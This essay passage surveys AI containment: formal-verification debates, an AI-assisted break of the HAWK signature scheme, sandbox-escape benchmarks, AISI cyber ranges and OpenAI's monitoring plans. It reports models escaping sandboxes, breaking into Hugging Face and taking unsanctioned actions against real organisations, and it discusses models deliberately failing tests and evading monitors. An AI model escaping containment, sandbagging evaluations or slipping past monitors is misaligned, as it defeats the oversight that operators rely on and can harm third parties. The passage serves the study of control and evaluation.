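The world model is the least plausible part, since it may have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling people much as Moon and Varshney handle the AI. The verifier would require the specification to hold for every human behaviour in some broad set, rather than predict what a person will do.

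Proponents of such proofs answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then a system that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but only 37% if it is one in a thousand. However, $\varepsilon$ has to cover anything the AI might do, and engineers who estimated it from ordinary operation would underestimate it for an AI that searches for situations in which the model is wrong.

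Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a good enough world model must be possible, because an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would itself need accurate predictions. This is a fair reply to the claim that the world is unpredictable. But an attacker needs to predict only one route out of containment well, while the verifier needs a model that covers every route and that people can check.

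Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) state the programme most boldly in *Provably safe systems*, where they write that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible." They imagine hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the hardware's safety requirements. An AI could write the program and the proof, but not the software that checks the proof. This division makes sense because proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and one checker for general mathematics is 300 lines long.

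Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that way. This is right in principle for a finite computer, since checking every possible state would itself be a proof. But such a proof could be far too long to write down, so an operator who lacks one can't conclude that there is a flaw.

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers are physical. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This gave them assurance about the system's design, but not about the landing. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would have left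 most of the risk.

Biology is much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety. Dickson replies that the leading simulation of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesis machine were correct, the buyer would still have to check whether the actual machine matched the one in the proof.

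Omohundro answered that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify whatever already exists. He also described a narrower goal of protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, which would require software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak signals and cryptography that withstands mathematical attack. Dickson's point about biology matters little for that goal, but his point about matching a proof to a physical machine still applies. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, also favours using AI to write verified software, but rejects this as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because developers who gave up generally capable AI in favour of this approach couldn't compete.

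*Containment Verification* gives some support to both sides of this dispute. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that proofs about software would take little effort with AI, and this is now true for a very small framework. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought the serious difficulties lay in modelling and specification, and silent abstention was a failure of specification. His main objection hardly affects the theorem, which makes no claim about the physical world, but it does affect the premise that nothing bypasses the layer.

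### An assumption that experts had reviewed

Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would rely on cryptography, for example by checking digital signatures before it acts. A signature scheme gives its owner a secret key for signing and gives everyone else a public key for checking the result. The number of possible secret keys is finite, so an attacker could in principle forge a signature by trying them all. The protection comes from the amount of computation this search takes, so the guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to complete it, even when the scheme is part of a system that its designers call provably safe.

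Cryptographers' proofs about signature schemes usually show that anyone who can forge a signature can also solve some problem X. They believe X is hard largely because capable people have tried to solve it and failed.

HAWK was a signature scheme of this kind, designed to withstand quantum computers. *Hawk* (Ducas, Postlethwaite and colleagues, 2022) related forgery to a new mathematical problem, the "one more short vector problem". *On the Quantum Security of HAWK* (Fehr and Huang) extended the proof to attackers with quantum computers. In May 2026 the US standards institute NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of its competition for new signature schemes (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026, *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*).

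By the end of June a model had found a much better attack, which its developer published in July. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview worked with one researcher to weaken HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review, using about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on managing the project. HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but nobody had found a usable one. One copy of the model dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second copy made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

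Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give the new costs for the two larger versions, and Anthropic gives them for the smallest:

| Version | Estimated cost of finding the key, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ |

Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on a single server. The larger versions remain out of reach, since a machine performing $10^{18}$ operations a second would need about ten million years to perform $2^{108}$ of them. But the computation needed to attack HAWK-512 had fallen by a factor of about four trillion. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after the attack became public (The Hacker News, 2026).

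The proofs remained valid after the attack, because a proof that forgery is at least as hard as X holds even if X turns out to be easier than people thought. The mistake was in the estimate of how hard the underlying problem was, which depended on who had been searching for a solution.

Finding the attack didn't require superhuman ability. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that his team had pushed the design "one step too far" for efficiency. A person reached similar results later the same week. NIST hadn't treated the assumptions as settled, and its May report, as quoted in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), encouraged further analysis of them. Older and better-studied assumptions may be much safer, and the attack doesn't apply to Falcon, a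 related scheme that NIST chose earlier. HAWK is therefore good evidence that two years of review can miss an attack within reach, but it only weakly suggests that cryptography in general will fail.

Models can also help researchers show that an attack doesn't work. In June 2026 four researchers proposed a far more damaging attack on HAWK that depended on several unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days building it with the help of AI models and found that one of the assumptions failed. When he doubled the size of the problem, a quantity that drives how much computation the attack needs grew about 360-fold, much too fast for the attack to work as claimed.

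The PocketFlow proof doesn't rely on the kind of assumption that failed for HAWK, because checking whether a tool is on a list doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. A real deployment probably would rely on such an assumption, at least if it used signatures to confirm that packages were genuine or that a person had approved a change to the policy. Its designers could use longer keys to leave a margin for better attacks, but restoring HAWK's original level of security would have meant doubling its key size, which would have removed the efficiency that made it attractive.

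## The view that guarantees hold up to a measurable capability threshold

HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme after an attack undermined it. Some AI researchers want developers to stop relying on containment in a similar way, but to find the weakness themselves. A developer would rely on containment for as long as tests show that the model can't defeat it, then switch to a different kind of safety argument. The developer wouldn't have to prove that escape is impossible, or that a sandbox could hold a superintelligence, because it would have stopped relying on the sandbox long before models became that capable. But the tests have to detect the danger in time, and the results of 2026 suggest that this may be difficult.

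### From inability to trustworthiness

The plan is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in six British industries already write safety cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could put into one, and expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more powerful:

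| Argument | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers |
| Control | The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe given the measures that restrict it |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause a catastrophe but will behave as intended |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the AI to be safe |

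"Inability" has a stricter meaning here than it did for the sandboxed coding agent. Clymer and colleagues reserve the word for an AI that would be harmless even without its sandbox. They would call it a control argument if the case for safety depended on the agent being unable to escape. In the earlier notation, let $E_0$ be a setting without restrictions and $E$ the sandbox. An inability argument claims that $F(c,E_0) \cap H = \varnothing$, and a control argument claims only that $F(c,E) \cap H = \varnothing$.

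Both claims can fail as $c$ rises, but the inability claim normally fails first, because the sandbox leaves the AI fewer options. The AI therefore crosses a lower capability threshold when it becomes able to do serious harm without restrictions, and a higher one when it becomes able to do so despite them. The sandbox matters most between these thresholds. Above the higher one, the developer needs evidence about the AI's disposition.

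To show that an AI is below either threshold, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) lists strategies the AI could use to cause a catastrophe. The team then designs easier tasks that the AI would have to be able to do before it could carry out those strategies, and trains the AI to do them. If the AI still fails, it probably can't carry out the strategies. The training is meant to rule out the possibility that the AI could do the tasks but didn't try. For a control argument, the red team also assumes that some copies of the AI will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the AI having good intentions. Clymer and colleagues think the hardest premise to justify may be that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the AI and its users. They also want auditors to keep checking a safety case after approving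 it, and to revoke the approval if new evidence undermines it.

In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) apply the same sequence to an AI that tries to talk a company's employees into giving it more access. They thought that the systems of 2025 probably couldn't carry out an advanced attack, so an inability argument was enough. More capable systems would need control, such as monitoring their conversations with staff. Once nobody could reliably control the systems, the developer would have to argue that they wouldn't try to manipulate staff. The inability and control arguments therefore both hold only while the AI stays below some level of capability.

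This plan assumes that the next argument is ready when the developer needs it. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current methods of showing trustworthiness "largely insufficient". A developer whose model crosses the higher threshold may therefore have no other argument to switch to, in which case following the plan means not running the model.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

AI companies have written capability thresholds into their rules. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

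OpenAI rates a model Critical for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. It also rates a model Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Astra was the first model to get this rating. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August, after a few days of test results, that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on a test of attacking known flaws, but it might have read about those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from 20 recent flaws,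 and while working on it Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of the sandbox of a well-protected web browser.

The wording of the threshold leaves room for disagreement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Whether this finding conflicts with the Critical rating depends on how well defended a target has to be to count toward the threshold.

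Critical is also a judgement about many systems at once, so an operator can't use it to predict whether one particular sandbox will hold. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, so the July model was below that threshold, yet it got past the boundary around it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that by mid-August the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

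### Measuring escape directly

In March 2026 researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), published a test that comes closer to what a sandbox operator wants to know. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 scenarios involving containers, a common and lightweight kind of sandbox that shares the core of its host machine's operating system. Each scenario has a container with a known type of weakness that the researchers deliberately added. The easier weaknesses are misconfigurations of a kind that busy developers often leave behind. The harder ones are flaws in the software itself, which an agent can exploit only through several difficult steps.

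To test escapes safely, the researchers put each container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. A file in the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a secret string, and the agent succeeds by reporting it. The researchers tell the agent that it is in a container and must get out, but not what the weakness is. Nothing monitors the agent, so it doesn't need to be stealthy.

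Each model made five attempts per scenario, using up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The large models usually escaped on the two easiest of five difficulty levels, whose scenarios would each take a security professional under half an hour. On the middle level, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of attempts. No model escaped on the two hardest levels. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest scenarios would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

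Newer models were available within two months, and Marchand and colleagues tested them with 100 million tokens per attempt. The last four rows below are calculated from the number of failures they report for each of these models, assuming 90 attempts each.

| Model | Budget per attempt, in tokens | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku | 2.5 million | 18% |
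| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario. Marchand and colleagues compare this 100% with a 56% success rate for Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, but the comparison exaggerates the change. The 56% is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the 100% is the share of scenarios with at least one success in five attempts, and Mythos Preview had 40 times the budget. Even so, the benchmark could no longer measure how much better the next model was. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts the sandbox crashed, which the researchers count as a failure because a crash in real use would attract attention and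 stop the agent.

### One model, many thresholds

These results don't establish a single escape threshold for any model. With the same tools and budget, Opus 4.5 could reliably escape a badly configured container but never escaped one that had only the hardest flaws. An operator therefore has to specify the sandbox when asking whether Opus 4.5 is below the threshold.

They also have to state the token budget. Across all the scenarios, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The newer models followed this pattern on easy scenarios until they reached 100%, but levelled off on hard ones, largely because they were crashing their sandboxes. Many of the shorter attempts cost only about a dollar. Marchand and colleagues conclude that token budgets, retries and parallel copies "can move a system across capability thresholds" without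 any change to the model itself.

An agent's success also depends on what it knows. The researchers repeated the test after telling GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. Both did much better at budgets below 100,000 tokens. With larger budgets, Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios roughly doubled, while GPT-5 did about as well as it had without the hint. No model in these tests had a search tool, and one that did might be able to look up the hint itself.

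The $c$ in $F(c,E)$ therefore has to cover the model together with its tools, information and budget. The claim "Opus 4.5 can't escape from this container" is incomplete because it leaves out the last three. A tester can establish a narrower claim, such as that Opus 4.5 failed to escape in five attempts with a command line, no search tool and 2.5 million tokens. Even this is weaker evidence that it can't escape than it sounds, because a model with a 45% chance of escaping on each attempt would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

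### A smooth rise and a sudden break

The log-linear rise is an average over many different weaknesses, and an operator may depend on only one boundary. The smooth trend therefore doesn't show that the operator could watch the risk grow and stop at a comfortable point.

Suppose that each of 18 sandboxes has a threshold, a token budget below which a certain model never escapes and at or above which it always does. Six thresholds lie between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, six between 100,000 and a million, and six between a million and 10 million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The model then escapes from a third of the sandboxes at 100,000 tokens, two thirds at a million and all of them at 10 million. The overall escape rate rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget, even though each sandbox fails suddenly. The owner of a sandbox with a threshold of two million would see no escapes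 at 100,000 or a million tokens, then an escape on every attempt at two million. Real escapes involve more luck than this, but Marchand and colleagues also warn that failure at 100,000 tokens doesn't rule out success at a larger budget, because individual weaknesses needn't follow the average.

A boundary that takes many steps to cross can produce a similar effect as the model improves. If an attack has 32 steps, the agent completes each with probability $p$, and any failure ends the attempt, it succeeds with probability $p^{32}$:

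| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Performance on each step, tested separately, would improve steadily from good to excellent, but someone who tested only the whole attack would see it fail almost every time and then succeed often.

"Threshold" and "gradual decline" can describe the same facts. A company with thousands of differently configured sandboxes would see escapes become gradually more common as models became more capable, but any one sandbox may stop being secure all at once. In practice, the developer has to choose a capability threshold by deciding how much risk to accept.

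### The cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges show this pattern in real models. A range is a simulated computer network for a model to attack. Attacking it takes many of the skills an agent would need to escape a well-built sandbox. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6, so an increase of about 40% in average steps came with a rise in the success rate from zero to 30%. The network had no active defenders, and actions that would normally set off alarms carried no penalty. Mythos Preview was still improving when it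 reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

By May, a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but solving a range that the earlier version couldn't finish is better evidence of a change. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model release.

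AISI then built a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The model's goal is to take control of the research systems. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and that nobody deliberately planted a way in. A US security company helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped review its design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the work took five months. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

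The result, published on 1 December, was as close to all-or-nothing as a test can get:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success on Irregular's short hacking tasks rose from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and using flaws. Irregular saw a sharp increase on longer and more realistic scenarios, so an evaluator who looked only at the short tasks would have missed most of the change.

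Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Protective software ran on the network's machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms. One of the built-in Windows defences was off, and the machines lacked recent security updates. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. AISI plans to test future models from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

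The absence of defenders matters most for containment. In the earlier calculation with three layers of safeguards, an agent's chance of getting out depended on how often its attempts worked and how often monitors caught the failures. Zero Energy measured the first but barely tested the second. On Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The NCSC warned against treating the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Astra has clearly crossed the threshold for a hardened but unmonitored network, but the threshold for a monitored one is still unknown and may be much higher.

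### Finding the line before a model crosses it

A control argument depends on an upper limit on what a model can do, but a test can establish only a lower limit. A model that fails to escape during a test may still be capable of escaping, and may have lacked the budget, the right tools or the inclination.

GPT-5.2 was newer than GPT-5 but escaped about half as often. Marchand and colleagues suggest that recent training might have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also gave up before using its whole budget in 92% of its failures, and wrote something resembling a refusal in about 46% of its attempts. Opus 4.5 never gave up early. Reluctance may therefore explain part of GPT-5.2's low score, and different instructions or a little retraining might remove it. This is why Clymer and colleagues want a red team to train the model on the tasks before concluding that it can't do them. SandboxEscapeBench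 used a minimal prompt and made no special effort to draw out the models' full abilities.

A model might also fail on purpose if it recognised the test, and hiding the test is hard. In April, AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

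Even when models make a full effort, their capabilities are growing faster than tests can easily measure. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time an expert would need, and estimates the length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded both trends. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it more than doubles in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI keeps the token budget at 2.5 million partly because success rates without that limit are too high to calculate a length.

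The testing is itself dangerous, as Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of this kind in July. While AISI was comparing two cyber ranges over 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Putting one sandbox inside another is a sensible answer, provided the outer one is much stronger. But the people who build tests make mistakes too. While developing SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues discovered four unintended ways out of the containers because models had used them. AISI and its partners overlooked the misconfiguration in Zero Energy. Both groups were experts who had been paying close attention to security, yet they were wrong about which actions their environments permitted.

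### How large a margin

The usual engineering answer to an uncertain limit is to stay well short of it. Suppose that an expert would need $H$ hours to get through a boundary, and that tests show a model reliably completing tasks of $h$ hours. Let $g$ be the factor by which the tests understate its ability, $T$ the number of months until the next test, and $D$ the doubling time in months. The operator should stop relying on the boundary when

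$$h \times g \times 2^{T/D} \ge H.$$

The table gives the longest task that a model could reliably complete before the operator should stop relying on the boundary. It is based on a boundary that would take an expert 20 hours to get past, and on a guess that the tests understate the model's ability fourfold.

| Doubling time | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
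| 4.7 months | 3.2 hours | 51 minutes |
| 2.35 months | 2.1 hours | 9 minutes |

Frequent testing makes the rule fairly tolerant of errors in the trend. With a test every three months, a doubling time half as long as expected lowers the limit from 3.2 hours to 2.1 hours. With yearly tests, the same error lowers it from 51 minutes to 9 minutes, and a model could go far past the boundary before the next test.

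The guessed factor of four is the weak part of this estimate. It has to account for larger budgets, better tools and reluctance. It also has to account for AISI measuring tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, whereas an agent trying to escape may need to succeed only once. Nobody knows this factor well, and task length only roughly predicts difficulty for a model.

Instead of using the formula, a developer could test the boundary itself until it had shown that the risk was small. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period a system is in use. If the developer applied that limit to escape and expected 1,000 serious attempts in that period, each attempt could have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million failed attempts in a row. A large company could afford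 that at a dollar per test, the price of many SandboxEscapeBench attempts. But a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs $168, and at that price the tests would cost about $500 million. The developer would also have to repeat them for each new model, set of tools or budget.

An easier way to get a margin is to give the model advantages in the test that it won't have in use. The tester can tell it where the weakness is, start it partway through the boundary, remove the defenders and multiply its budget. If it still fails, the operator has a margin that doesn't depend on forecasting a trend. The misconfiguration in Zero Energy gave Astra extra access, which makes its result somewhat less impressive. If GPT-5.6 Sol started with the same access, its failure is better evidence of inability than a failure from the intended starting point would have been. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier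 AI risk* (2026), the company now tests its own containment by having teams of its strongest models try to get out.

OpenAI left another kind of margin with Astra by imposing stricter controls before it was sure that the model was Critical. Waiting for certainty would have delayed those controls by more than three weeks. But Astra had already acquired its abilities under the earlier safeguards when tests revealed them in August. To catch such a change during training, a developer has to test checkpoints and set the alarm below the capability level it is worried about.

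A wider margin also means that a developer must sooner give up a sandbox that would probably have held and rely instead on evidence about the model's disposition. OpenAI, by contrast, currently depends most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and shifts towards relying on alignment as the model gains wider access. That is reasonable for a new model whose character is still unknown. But it also means that the company's most capable models spend the period when they are least understood inside the kind of boundary that Clymer and colleagues expect to become inadequate as models grow more capable.

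## The view that defences can grow as fast as the systems they contain

Containment may keep up with more capable models because developers can use those models to strengthen it. A capable model can look for holes in a sandbox before an untrusted agent finds them, and can watch the agent while it works. On this view, containment will become inadequate only if models improve faster than the boundaries around them. A sandbox that 2026 models have helped to harden might hold a 2026 agent even if one built in 2024 can't.

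On this view, the capability threshold of a guarantee depends on the strength of the defences, $g$, and the guarantee becomes $F(c,E(g)) \cap H = \varnothing$. Raising capability $c$ alone may eventually break the guarantee, but an operator who also raises $g$ may be able to keep it. This would reverse the loosening described earlier, in which owners gave better agents more access.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of attackers and defenders who both use AI, gives relative strength a precise form. Let $q$ be the level of insecurity, $a$ the attacker's investment in AI and $d$ the defender's. The arms race ratio is

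$$R = \frac{\partial q/\partial a}{-\,\partial q/\partial d}.$$

When $R$ is below 1, an extra unit of defensive AI lowers insecurity by more than an extra unit of offensive AI raises it. But $R$ changes as the race goes on, because attackers can also use AI to make defensive AI less effective. This adds $|\delta'(a)|\,d/\delta(a)$ to the ratio, where $\delta(a)$ is the effectiveness of defensive AI against an attacker who has invested $a$. The added term grows with $d$, so a defender who relies more on AI loses more when an attacker learns to fool it.

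Some defences can also improve only up to a limit. In the earlier three-layer example, making the agent ten times as good at getting past each layer more than cancels the benefit of increasing the share of failed attempts that monitors catch from a tenth to all of them. Monitors can't catch more than every failed attempt, so the operator has to strengthen the layers too.

### OpenAI's attempt to keep pace

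OpenAI committed to this approach in August 2026, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three safeguards: monitoring, alignment, and security measures that limit what AI systems can access or affect. Monitoring and security measures are part of a model's surroundings, while alignment concerns its disposition. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models", and thinks this will let all three safeguards "scale with model capability".

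OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for work that runs code written by a model. It designed its network controls so that a single break-in isn't enough to open a route to the internet, and it is investing in models that continuously test these boundaries with simulated attacks.

OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

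OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. If the proportion holds, a company that runs ten times as many agents can do ten times as much monitoring without spending a larger share of its budget. This is a good answer to the worry that people can't read everything thousands of agents write. But it only addresses the volume of work, and the same 20% may catch a smaller share of a cleverer model's attempts to get around its controls.

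Human judgement is harder to scale. An hour for the alert and the decision is short compared with the roughly 15 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy. But GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, and three more improvements of that size would bring the model's time below an hour.

OpenAI's defences had also fallen behind before August. Its earlier monitoring focused on the work the company considered riskiest and didn't cover all training and use of models with tools. To catch up, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimates that investigating the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million in computing alone. A developer can therefore restore the balance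 by holding back its models as well as by improving its defences, but holding them back often will be costly if it has competitors.

### When both sides get better at finding flaws

Scholars of the "offence-defence balance", which compares what each side must invest to win, have found that one side can gain even when attackers and defenders get equally good new tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites work by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who argued that in cybersecurity, growth in both sides' investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

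A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share $p$ of them. The defender fixes a share $f$ of those it finds before anyone can use them. The attacker is left, on average, with

$$100\,p\,(1-fp)$$

usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix 12% |
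|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 87 |

The strongest technical argument for expecting defences to keep up is that software has a limited number of flaws, and a defender can hope to remove nearly all of them. If defenders fix everything they find, better tools eventually leave the attacker with almost nothing. But the number of usable flaws peaks at $p = 1/(2f)$, so if defenders fix half or less of what they find, the number never falls as tools improve, and every improvement helps the attacker.

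Fixing flaws is a separate skill from finding them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that one model might be better at finding flaws and another at patching them, and that the outcome depends on how the two interact.

### How many flaws got fixed in 2026

The best public figures on fixing come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let organisations that maintain critical software search it for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for its own scanning on a public dashboard:

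| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them (last column of the earlier table). Many of the reports were recent, so the share should rise.

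VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. The security firm counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger of findings, 15 more than in September, and called the result "a staggering failure". But the ledger probably understates the fixes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company reveals the details of a finding only when the disclosure window closes, which gives maintainers time to act before the flaw becomes public. The dashboard's total number of patches rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that Garrity compared with the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Even 208 is small compared with the nearly 12,000 additional possible flaws that Claude models found in that time.

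The bottleneck is human review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step". By October it had begun sending thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, analysed 34 such reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. The outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so the quality of unreviewed reports may vary a good deal between projects.

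Open-source software is probably an unusually hard case, because whoever finds a flaw can't make the maintainer fix it. A company can fix flaws in its own products itself, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that such fixes don't appear in Anthropic's ledger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A developer securing its own sandboxes is in a position more like Oracle's than that of an open-source project such as curl.

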